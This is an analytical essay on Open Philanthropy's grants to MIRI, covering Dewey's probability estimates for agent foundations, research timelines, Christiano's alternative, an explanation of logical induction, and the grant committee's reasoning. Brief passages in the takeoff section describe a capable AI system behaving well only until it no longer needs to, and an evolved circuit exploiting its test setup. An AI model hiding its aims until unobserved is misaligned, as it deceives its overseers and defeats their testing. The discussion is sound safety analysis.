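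The theory also had few supporters among AI researchers, which counted against it. Another reader objected that most researchers had never heard of it. But Dewey gave most weight to Open Philanthropy's advisors, who knew the work well, and other ideas from MIRI had spread. Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his research, and people at his Berkeley centre were publishing on how to specify values and tolerate error. So MIRI's isolation from universities can't fully explain why the theory had so few supporters.

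The best evidence for the opposite view came from decision theory. Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI had made a very significant advance there, mainly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work told him so. Few other philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He acknowledged that AI researchers might be overlooking the rest of MIRI's theory for the same reasons, but he knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied the rest and vouched for it.

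### A rival that suited deep learning

Dewey's largest reservation was that another approach, which he called learning to reason from humans and took mostly from Christiano, looked better. Most machine learning systems learn whatever internal method gets good results. Under this approach, people would instead train the system's reasoning directly, so that each step matched a human demonstration or won human approval. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system would also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them and check with people.

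Christiano argued that a system doesn't need a perfect model of human judgement, because even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. In his view, a system that starts with a roughly right idea of what people want will ask them questions and avoid manipulating them, and they can then correct its remaining mistakes.

Dewey thought the approach fitted existing AI research so well that he would be very surprised if nobody could apply it to early advanced systems. It also relied less on researchers finding and formally solving every important problem of reasoning before building anything. He admitted that his arguments were loose and that people had done little work on the approach. Learned reasoning rules might be much harder to scale safely than rules written by people, and parts of MIRI's theory might turn out to be necessary after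 all.

### From 25% to 10%

Dewey put the chance that MIRI's theory would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, with a question mark. After also accounting for the shortage of advocates, he estimated a chance of about 20% that a mature theory would significantly help if people did relatively little other alignment research. He was about 75% confident that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, was more promising, and he expected the theory to add little if people did a reasonable amount of that research. This lowered his estimate to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to decisions.

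If there were a 75% chance that other research made the theory redundant, independently of everything else, only a quarter of the 20% would remain, or 5%. His figure is higher because it leaves room for the theory to help alongside other methods, or in cases where they fail. It also includes some deference to MIRI's researchers, who were thoughtful, had a good record on AI risk, and were much more optimistic than he was. He thought it would be a mistake to give only, say, a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth.

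Timing affects these numbers through Dewey's 25% estimate. He wrote that the theory was unlikely to apply well "especially if advanced AI is reached soon", since early systems would be more likely to resemble those of 2017. A large portion of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different, and he didn't know how to gather much evidence about that case. His estimate therefore averages over both cases, and he expected far less from the theory if advanced AI resembled the systems of 2017.

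He never split the 10% between them, but an invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives early through deep learning, and that a mature theory has only a 1% chance of helping if it does. For the overall chance to be 10%, the theory must have an 11% chance of helping in all other cases, because 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 11% = 10%. The middle column of the table shows how the overall chance changes if the 1% and the 11% stay fixed and only the chance of early deep-learning AI varies. The last column does the same for a 5% chance of helping in the early case, which means about 10.6% otherwise.

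| Chance of early AI through deep learning | Overall chance of helping, if 1% in the early case | Overall chance of helping, if 5% in the early case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 6% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 2% | 5.6% |

With the numbers in the middle column, two people could agree completely about the theory and still differ fivefold about its value, only because they disagree about when and how AI will arrive. That disagreement matters much less in the last column, where the theory has even a modest chance of applying to deep learning.

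The 10% in the first row is close to Open Philanthropy's own estimate. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and called this view moderately robust. Open Philanthropy later restated it as at least 10% by 2036. The estimate was a minimum and covered every route to transformative AI, so the figure for deep learning alone could be somewhat lower or much higher. Karnofsky reached his estimate partly through long technical discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, three of the four advisors who judged MIRI's work in 2016.

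In his 10% estimate, Dewey also assumes that the theory has already reached "a high level of maturity". It may not mature in time, especially if AI comes early, and this lowers the chance that it helps. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory has a 25% chance of maturing before early AI and a 60% chance of maturing before late AI. In the example above, the chance that the theory helps then falls from 1% to 0.25% if AI comes early, and from 11% to 6.6% if it comes late. The overall chance is about 6% if early AI has a 10% probability and 0.9% if it has a 90% probability.

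### Shannon, Turing and Bayes

Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test of basic theory. Hutter had combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as a preference for simple explanations and a search through possible futures, and the combination adds little for someone who knows them. Soares preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Bayesian probability is useful in machine learning even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and he expected a good account of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. He wasn't sure whether he and Dewey disagreed or had misunderstood each other. Dewey said he would think more before answering.

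Soares referred Dewey to a July 2015 post for the longer argument. In it, MIRI (2015) explained that it chose problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler. One example was a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, that has to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Programmers know in principle how to use such a computer for a different task, winning points from an indestructible box that asks questions and scores the answers. The program would be a limited version of AIXI, and it would never have to look inside its models of the box.

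A program meant to make diamond gets no outside score for how much it has made. It has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody knew how to write that program, even for a computer with unlimited power. MIRI thought that solving such problems would help however AI turned out to work and whenever it arrived.

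The historical examples support the idea that people can lay foundations before a technology exists, but they are less encouraging about deadlines. MIRI points out that 46 years passed between Shannon's chess paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. It calls probability theory a particularly good analogy for its work, but also says that philosophers and mathematicians reasoned themselves into paradoxes for hundreds of years before Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. Turing's work is the best example of theory preceding a technology by less than twenty years. He published his theory of computation in 1936, and the first stored-program computer ran in 1948.

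Soares didn't think people would need MIRI's theory to build AGI, and said he would be considerably less worried if they did.

Taylor explained the worry using AlphaGo, whose designers understand the search procedure and the training method but not what the trained network does when it evaluates a move. MIRI feared that in future systems the capable long-term planning would happen inside the part that nobody understands, and that its goals would be more or less random. It hoped that good planning has a simple core, which researchers could discover and build into the part that designers understand. Taylor added that MIRI's focus on problems such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly, which fits Dewey's experience of trying to write the argument down.

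If Taylor's account is right, a theory is most necessary when AI comes through deep learning, because that is when designers understand their systems least. It is also hardest to use then, because developers would have to abandon a method that works, and the less time they have, the less likely they are to do that.

### Why more money might not speed it up

An argument by Yudkowsky suggests that if the theory needs 25 years, a donor may not be able to get it in ten by paying for more researchers. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) said he thought slower growth would make friendly AI, or FAI, likelier. He suspected that research on unfriendly AI can make better use of many people working at once, and "requires less serial depth of research". Research has serial depth when each step depends on the result of the one before. *Economic growth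 and parallelization of work*, a discussion of his claim, gives the reasoning behind it, which is that safety insights probably build on one another more than insights in AI generally do, so a faster economy helps AI research more than it helps safety.

Soares illustrated this with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In the model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, so 180 researchers would finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years because their steps must be done in order. The four pieces can proceed at the same time, but adding researchers doesn't speed any of them up. If AGI is 26 years away, the research is finished a year before AGI arrives. If something brings AGI forward by two years, the four pieces are still unfinished when it arrives, even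 if all 900 person-years of parallel work are complete.

The model assumes the 25-year figure and can't test it. Soares defended the figure by pointing to the history of science. He doubted that anyone could develop something like general relativity without a researcher going away for years to rework the basic concepts. He also thought technical fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to see it differently. If alignment needed three such generational changes, even a large field could not fit them into five years. Even 25 years seemed fast to him. He considered theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation among the most serial parts of alignment research, and observation of existing systems among the most parallel.

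A reader pointed out that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theoretical work, fields where unusually many steps have to be done in sequence, whereas engineering speeds up dramatically in wartime. The reply was that many engineers can be hired once somebody has worked out what the problem is, and that alignment had not reached that stage. Another reader thought people might never need a full theory. Rough practical methods could be good enough for each generation of AI, and the aligned systems of one generation could help align the next. This approach would work only if AI improved slowly and developers held back whenever the methods fell behind. The reader expected at least a few years between AI that matches an ordinary person and AI that matches the best human minds.

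MIRI's statements about growth changed over time. In 2015 MIRI said its approach could scale up dramatically because it had produced a very large number of open problems and had only three researchers to work on them. Adding researchers helps if the problems are separate, but not if the answer to one supplies the concepts for the next. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but that its newer, software-based research could use good engineers from many backgrounds. He also said that "haste is essential", and thought it very possible that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time with the help of such people. His optimism about the deadline therefore depended much more on the newer work than on hiring for agent foundations.

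A grant could still keep a few suitable mathematicians working, let them start sooner, or pay for several lines of research in case one failed. But if Soares was right, more money could not produce the theory quickly. Someone who expected AGI in ten years would therefore have little reason to fund a series of research steps that would take 25 years, unless they also expected to gain time or thought the first few steps were useful by themselves.

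Soares seems to have reasoned along these lines. He wrote that when the long-term future goes well, it is mostly because of major progress on alignment over the coming years and decades. He explained in a footnote that "decades" was longer than his median timeline, but that he expected more time in the cases that end well. So he could think AGI would probably arrive too early and still want theory for the cases where it didn't. He wrote that research in the style of agent foundations was neglected and deserved far more effort, but he was far too pessimistic about it to want humanity to rely on it alone.

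### Trying the easier approach first

Christiano thought his own approach had about a 50% chance of working, and understood MIRI's view to be that it obviously couldn't. He thought people should try the easy approaches extensively before asking everyone to commit to a very hard one. In his plan, a person first spends an hour on a task while an AI system learns to do it in milliseconds. That system can then spend an hour on something harder and train a successor to do it just as quickly, and so on. He hoped each system would be smarter than the last, yet still reason in ways that people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster.

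Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the two sides disagreed partly about what counts as easy. He expected an average game theorist to find MIRI's framework, with its explicit goals, much less strange than a chain of systems training one another.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked on decision theory himself, worried that Christiano's plan might look better than MIRI's only because fewer critics had searched it for faults. He thought people had discussed it perhaps a tenth as much, or less. He also asked how a system that sticks to reasoning its overseers approve of could compete with one that uses whatever works. Christiano answered that he was already writing code, which gave critics something definite to attack, and that many of the faults they found would also turn up in MIRI's approach. He agreed that competing with unaligned AI was desirable, but said his approach didn't strictly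 require it.

Whether to try the easier approach first depends on how far away AGI is. Suppose a proper trial takes ten years and MIRI's theory takes 25, so that doing one after the other takes 35 years and doing both at once takes 25. If AGI is 30 years away, people have to start on the theory within five years, when the trial is only half finished and they don't yet know whether they need the theory. If AGI is 15 years away, the theory will be late either way, and only the easier approach can help. If it is 50 years away, there is time to finish the trial first. The argument that theory is serial is therefore a good answer to Christiano for someone who expects AGI at an intermediate date, but a poor one for someone who expects it within twenty years. Christiano's objection was to rallying the whole community, though, which leaves room for a few people to work on the theory in the meantime.

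### A sudden takeoff

One reader of Dewey's essay thought the answer depended on how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takeoff is sudden, developers may have only one chance to get nearly everything right, which favours a design based on sound principles. If it is gradual, they can test systems, see warning signs and fix problems as they come up, as they do with ordinary software. The reader thought a sudden takeoff was unlikely and so preferred other research.

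MIRI had already given an example of how testing can mislead. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One of its designs ignored the parts engineers normally use and used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested designs only on a simulated board without radio signals, they would not have seen that this could happen. MIRI expected much more capable search processes to cause much bigger surprises of this kind.

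Dewey disagreed that MIRI's approach was more principled. He thought the approaches differed in which parts of a system's behaviour people specify by hand and which it learns. He worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would be riskier, and for a first attempt he preferred a system that cooperates with correction. He also expected some serious misunderstandings to cause visible failures in earlier systems, from which researchers would learn that they needed deeper theory. But he conceded that some failures would not appear early, because a very capable system might behave well only until it no longer had to.

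Another reader pointed out that this last problem can also arise in a gradual takeoff. The reply was that a gradual takeoff would probably involve many AI systems. A system waiting for a good time to act would risk being overtaken by a rival, so it might act early and reveal itself.

A sudden takeoff would certainly make a finished theory more valuable, but it wouldn't help finish the theory sooner or make it fit neural networks. If deep learning led to a sudden takeoff in ten years, developers would badly need the theory and almost certainly wouldn't have it. The argument works better for a sudden takeoff that comes late.

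### How much time does each case need?

How long the theory would take to develop also depends on what people want from it. Rice and Manheim distinguish four cases with very different requirements.

Agent foundations research could produce useful insights along the way, and this needs hardly any time because a result can help as soon as somebody has it. Wei Dai has argued, for example, that decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision procedures could make AI systems fail. Rice and Manheim point out that this case is easy to defend because it doesn't claim that the research is better than any other, but a funder needs to know whether it is. Dai also said the research could do harm, because a better theory of reasoning might help people build AGI sooner, and this was partly why he stopped doing decision theory.

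MIRI uses the word "deconfusion" for making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gives the example of infinity. He could think about it clearly at 20, though the best mathematicians of 1700 could not, because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out the concepts. That took more than 150 years. His other example is AI risk. Soares says that in 1998 even people who are now serious thinkers on the subject said confused things about it, and that by 2014 anyone could learn to avoid these mistakes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That took 16 years, which would fit within a twenty-year timeline.

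The two examples also differ in how many steps separate them from AGI. Clearing up one of the confusions Soares lists, the idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, helps people understand AGI directly. A result about logical uncertainty first has to improve their understanding of machine learning, and that then has to improve their understanding of AGI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that imprecise theories don't hold up over that many steps. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, argued that work on machine learning also clears up confusion, so MIRI's mathematics might not be the best way to do it. If AGI came soon, work with fewer steps between it and real systems would be more likely to help.

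**Building a safe agent from an exact theory.** Researchers would have to finish the theory, find approximations that run on real computers and build a system from them. Rice and Manheim note that this work would be irrelevant if someone built AGI another way first. Christiano doubted that an exact theory exists, because he expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Chess has short and complete rules, yet it took 46 years to get from Shannon's description of a chess program to Deep Blue. Abram Demski of MIRI thought people would be able to build agents from the ground up "at some point", but gave no date. Of the four cases, this one depends most on having a lot of time and on developers changing their methods.

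A theory that could predict what any agent will do would be the most useful result if AGI arrived through deep learning, because developers would not have to change how they build anything. It is also extremely ambitious. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 shows that no general procedure can decide how arbitrary programs behave, so the theory would have to cover a narrower class of agents or make only rough predictions. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, was working towards such a theory and thought the problem was solvable. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had justified the research this way. Explaining the failures of a system like AlphaGo, the test Dewey wanted for MIRI's ideas, would have been a small step towards such a theory.

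## Why did larger grants follow an unfavourable review?

Open Philanthropy's second general grant to MIRI, in October 2017, was $3.75 million, seven and a half times the first. A machine learning researcher whom at least one of Open Philanthropy's advisors rated very highly had reviewed logical induction, MIRI's newest result, and liked it very much. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research on balance, but it now had more reason to think the research might be extremely valuable, and it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement. A committee set the size of the 2019 and 2020 grants, and Open Philanthropy published only a few sentences of reasons for them. It did not mention when advanced AI might arrive in its reasons for the 2017, 2019 or 2020 grants.

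### Probabilities as prices

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, and in logic every true statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated any digits.

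The traditional defence of the rules of probability, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave around 1930, is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can also be certain of winning if he knows a logical fact that the gambler hasn't worked out, so the argument requires the gambler to know all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea but considered only bookmakers who have limited time to calculate.

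"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and has to buy or sell shares at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process keeps proving theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has proved everything with a proof of at most n characters.

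A trader is a program that chooses what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. It counts as efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 90 cents, the price of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" is 5 cents, and the price of Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, is 98 cents. A trader might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2", sell three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sell one of Goldbach's conjecture. This costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98, or $2.47. The holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader makes money either way.

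Until the theorem-proving process settles a statement, nobody knows what a share in it is worth. A trader's net worth on day n therefore has a range of possible values, one for each way of labelling statements true or false that doesn't contradict what the process has proved by then. Write $T_i$ for the trades made on day $i$, $D_n$ for the statements proved by day $n$, and $\mathbb{W}$ for one such labelling. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

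$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

has a floor but no ceiling. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the paper, put it in terms of a trader with "finite risk tolerance" who earns unlimited profits. The floor is necessary because a gambler with unlimited credit, who doubles the stake after every loss, could otherwise seem to beat perfectly fair prices.

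A trader can exploit a market without buying a provable statement. Suppose the process proves that at least one of two statements is true but can never prove either one. If they cost 20 and 30 cents a share, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are together worth at least $10.

The definition would be useless if no set of prices could satisfy it, and one kind of statement seems to make it impossible to satisfy. An example is a statement that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is true, so everyone should buy it, and at 50 cents it is false, so everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can use that price.

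The same trick proves that logical inductors exist. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would make no trades. Garrabrant and colleagues give a procedure, which a computer can carry out, that lists all the efficient traders, combines them into one "supertrader" that takes more of them into account each day, and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has no trade worth making.

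### A distant digit of π

The digits of π illustrate what the definition achieves. For each n, the question is whether a particular digit of π is a 7, where the Ackermann function gives the digit's position. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth has too many digits for anyone to write down, so from there on it is hopeless to calculate the answer. As far as anyone knows, about one digit in ten is a 7, and there is no quick way to tell which.

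Suppose the market keeps pricing these statements at 30 cents. A trader sells one share, waits until the process has settled the answer, and then sells another. After 100 sales it has taken in $30 and paid out about $10, so it is about $20 ahead. After 1,000 sales it is about $200 ahead, and its profits keep growing without limit. It could lose $3.50 at first if the first five digits are all 7s, but its losses are limited because only one digit in ten is a 7 in the long run. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 30 cents. If the price stayed at 4 cents, another trader could buy 100 shares for $4 and collect about $10. The price has to be 10 cents for neither trader to gain anything.

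The trader has to wait between sales. If it sold a share every day, its unsettled bets would keep accumulating, and each could lose it 70 cents. There would always be some labelling, not yet ruled out, in which all those digits were 7s, so its worst possible net worth would fall without limit.

The argument also assumes that no efficient method can pick out the 7s. If one could, a trader could use it to buy the right shares, which would push the prices away from 10 cents towards the true answers. Each price eventually goes to $0 or $1 anyway, once the process has settled the question.

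### What follows from the definition

Most of the paper's proofs show that if the prices lacked some sensible property, an efficient trader could make unlimited money from the mistake.

Every price eventually settles, because if one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. In the long run, the prices also become fully consistent, with $1 for everything the process can prove and $0 for everything it can refute. The prices of statements it can neither prove nor refute obey the ordinary laws of probability.

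The more important theorems are about claims that have not yet been proved or disproved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and nobody can prove in general that its outputs follow this pattern. A logical inductor will eventually learn the pattern. From then on, it will assign a probability close to 1 by day n that the nth output is one of these numbers, even if running the program to check would take millions of days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones before he could verify them.

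A logical inductor also learns how statements are related. Even if it cannot predict which of the three numbers the program will output, its prices for the three possibilities will come to add up to about $1. If exactly three of seven statements are always true, the seven prices will come to add up to about $3, whichever three are true.

Its probabilities are also well calibrated in the long run. Of the statements it gives a probability of about 80%, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that the share of true ones settles down. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. Statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true. A reasoner who correctly gives each statement a probability of 50% may then see a billion in a row come out true.

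A logical inductor never becomes completely certain about a statement that the process can't settle. If the price of such a statement fell towards zero, a trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but each share might pay $1, so its possible profits would be unlimited. A similar theorem covers prediction of the physical world. In the long run, a logical inductor's probability for any sequence of observations is at least a fixed fraction of the probability from the simplicity weighting that AIXI uses. A program can calculate a logical inductor's prices, but not AIXI's weighting.

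MIRI was particularly interested in the results about self-reference because of the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor. A logical inductor based on a consistent system of arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any length that a program can specify. It learns to predict its own current probabilities accurately, and it trusts its future probabilities more than its present ones. This is part of the self-confidence that MIRI wanted, and it comes from learning from experience rather than from proof.

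Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a method of this kind, and logical inductors have 12 of them. The definition requires only two, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that efficient bookmakers can't exploit them, and the other ten follow. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, a computer scientist could see no reason why the properties in MIRI's earlier paper *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones. The new definition answers this complaint, because all of those properties follow from it. Logical inductors also respect logical relations while learning from patterns, which MIRI's earlier methods could not do together. These are good reasons for a specialist to rate the result well above the work in the 2016 review.

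### Why nobody can use it

MIRI's earlier papers had also drawn complaints about running time, which logical induction does not address. Each day the program has to run a growing collection of traders and then find prices at which their combined orders cancel out. If it tried every price in whole cents for only 100 statements, it would have 101 prices for each statement and about 10^200 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. To stop traders from going into debt, it also has to check their holdings against every combination of true and false that is still possible for the statements. For 100 independent unsettled statements, there are about 10^30 such combinations.

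Even a much faster program would have another problem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor eventually notices each pattern, but their bounds on when are too poor to be useful. The inductor has to wait until the supertrader includes a trader who can profit from the pattern and that trader has made enough money to move the price. The trader who sells shares in digits of π has to wait for the digit at the fourth position, which no physical computer will ever calculate.

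One of the paper's own theorems shows the same thing. Someone can replace all of a logical inductor's prices with zero on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor, so the definition puts no limit on how bad the prices may be before any particular date.

The method also has no way of choosing what to think about. An agent making a decision needs to spend its time on the few questions that affect the decision, whereas a logical inductor keeps refining its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and their paper doesn't contain a practical approximation.

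### The October 2017 grant

In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that logical induction was more impressive than its older work. Open Philanthropy replied, in effect, that it would remain very unsure about this until MIRI had written the result up. It then found a reviewer who was interested in AI safety and was rated as outstanding by both the machine learning community in general and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy said it had never before found anyone with these qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. It did not name the reviewer.

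Open Philanthropy would not usually give a laboratory a comparable grant based on one good review. But it already had other reasons for supporting MIRI, including the thoughtfulness of MIRI's staff, their unusual perspective and their long record on the subject, and the review strengthened that case. Its technical advisors' opinions and arguments, taken together, still left it sceptical of the value of the research. However, a weaker claim now seemed much better supported, that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

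A single enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder had to search for it. Suppose a valuable result would excite four outstanding researchers in ten, and a poor one would excite one in ten. If Open Philanthropy had asked one researcher, an excited answer would be four times as likely for a valuable result as for a poor one. If it had asked five and reported the best answer, the chance of finding an enthusiast would be 92% for a valuable result and 41% for a poor one, a ratio of only about two. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked.

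The review answers Open Philanthropy's earlier doubts about MIRI's progress better than its doubts about the agenda's potential. An excellent theorem about logical uncertainty is good evidence of progress, but much weaker evidence that logical uncertainty matters for the AI systems people will build. Open Philanthropy did not withdraw its advisors' consensus about early AI built by deep learning.

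Its other reason for the larger grant, unrelated to MIRI's research, was that it had become less worried about how a large sum would look. In 2016 it had chosen $500,000 partly because it had made few other grants in the field, so a bigger sum might have looked like a strong endorsement. By October 2017 it had made several more grants, including one to OpenAI.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, or 59% of the $2.12 million that MIRI spent in 2017, and two and a half times the annual rate of the first grant. It was less per year than the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected in 2016, but it ran for three years instead of two, so the total was $750,000 more. Open Philanthropy said it now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was half of a "conservative estimate" of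 what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018 to 2020, which works out at $2.5 million a year. It was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere.

MIRI spent $17.4 million in those three years, more than twice the $7.5 million that the estimate implied, so a grant meant to cover half of MIRI's costs would have covered about a fifth.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had warned that it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The 2017 grant was only loosely consistent with that warning. The review provided part of a stronger case, but the machine learning agenda, from which Open Philanthropy had also hoped for results, had added little to it. Open Philanthropy committed money for three years after only 14 months, which funded MIRI well past the reassessment planned for 2018.

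### A committee sets the size

The 2019 and 2020 grants came out of a different process. According to its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy had found it hard to decide how much to give its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, or to understand each of them well enough to hold them to account. It therefore formed a small committee of its own staff and outside advisors. The organisations sent in materials, and the members discussed them, including how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to set each grant.

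Averaging gives an enthusiastic minority considerable influence. If four members would give an organisation $1 million and the fifth would give it $6 million, the average is $2 million, twice what a majority vote would have produced. Open Philanthropy chose averages to leave room for individual judgement and keep its "hits-based philosophy", which means accepting that many grants will achieve little as long as a few achieve a great deal.

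In 2016 Open Philanthropy had compared agent foundations with other technical research on AI safety, whereas the committee compared MIRI with other large organisations in the effective altruism community, some of which did no technical research. An organisation can do badly in the first comparison and well in the second, or receive a larger grant simply because the committee's budget has grown. Open Philanthropy published neither the votes nor the size of the budget.

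According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), the grant was to pay for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Open Philanthropy's only explanation was that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had in earlier write-ups and that the committee's combined judgements had set the amount. In 2020 it repeated this explanation almost word for word for a grant nearly three times as large.

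The sentence was standard wording that Open Philanthropy also used for a grant to Ought, a laboratory that studied how to break hard questions into small pieces, and for doctoral places at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone had reassessed MIRI's research and reached the same view as in 2017. Taken literally, it means that Open Philanthropy was still sceptical when it made its largest grant to MIRI.

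MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private by default, so by 2019 reviewers could no longer judge it by its papers as they had in 2016. The committee relied partly on materials from the organisations themselves, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether these included MIRI's private research. It acknowledged that it was not providing the accountability, oversight and vetting it ideally would like to, and that other donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were. Anyone who gave to MIRI in those years because Open Philanthropy did was relying on less scrutiny than the $500,000 grant had received. Open Philanthropy called the committee an experiment and closed it in February 2022.

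The grants may have grown partly because MIRI did. The grants for 2020 and 2021 were to cover about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets, including about 10% from the co-funder, Ben Delo. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives its own part of the new grant as $6,243,750, which together with the money still due from 2019 comes to almost exactly half of those budgets. This may be a coincidence, but Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily, and in 2017 it had said it was open to giving more if MIRI could usefully spend more. If it was still aiming at half, its grants had to rise when MIRI's budget did. MIRI's budget had risen partly because its donors were so generous, so this explanation is somewhat circular.

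Delo's part in the 2020 grant is weak evidence of his view of agent foundations. According to MIRI, he had joined Open Philanthropy in funding a range of causes, from AI risk to pandemic preparedness, and he took advice from a separate organisation, Longview Philanthropy.

### What the decisions leave out

| Grant | Amount per year | Published reasons | Published view on when AI will arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
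| 2016 | $0.5M | doubts about its own assessment, MIRI's past contributions, few other funders | the research is especially unlikely to help if deep learning produces transformative AI within 20 years |
| 2017 | $1.25M | one very positive review, less worry about signalling | none |
| 2019 | $1.33M, on top of the 2017 grant | pros and cons much as before, committee's average | none |
| 2020 | $3.85M | pros and cons much as before, committee's average | none |

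Open Philanthropy did not mention timelines when it announced the grants of 2017, 2019 and 2020, or explain why the work was worth funding if AI was less than decades away. The closest it came in these documents was the word "long-termist", which it used for some of the committee's grantees and for the causes that Delo supported. The word refers to concern for the distant future, so a long-termist can still expect transformative AI within five years.

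The published reasoning also got shorter as the grants got larger. Open Philanthropy wrote several thousand words about its $500,000 grant, a few paragraphs about the $3.75 million grant and a few sentences about the $7.7 million grant. A committee member may well have thought hard about timelines before voting, but nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell which way that affected the vote.

### A small chance of a large benefit

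The "nontrivial chance" in the 2017 decision can justify a grant on its own, even if the donor doesn't believe there is plenty of time. A donor who funds many projects can accept that most of them will fail. The case for each grant depends on how much good the project would do if it worked, how likely it is to work, and whether someone else would have funded it anyway.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that conventional safety research has a 20% chance of producing a benefit of 10 units and a 50% chance of being funded by someone else. The expected value of the donor's money is 0.2 × 10 × 0.5, or 1 unit. Suppose a theory like MIRI's has only a 2% chance of success if there is time to finish it, but would produce a benefit of 100 units and has only a 20% chance of finding another funder. The expected value is then 0.02 × 100 × 0.8, or 1.6 units. If the theory is worthless whenever AI arrives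 early, the 1.6 units must be multiplied by the chance that AI does not arrive early.

| Chance that AI arrives too early for the theory | Expected value of funding the theory | Expected value of funding conventional research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 1 |
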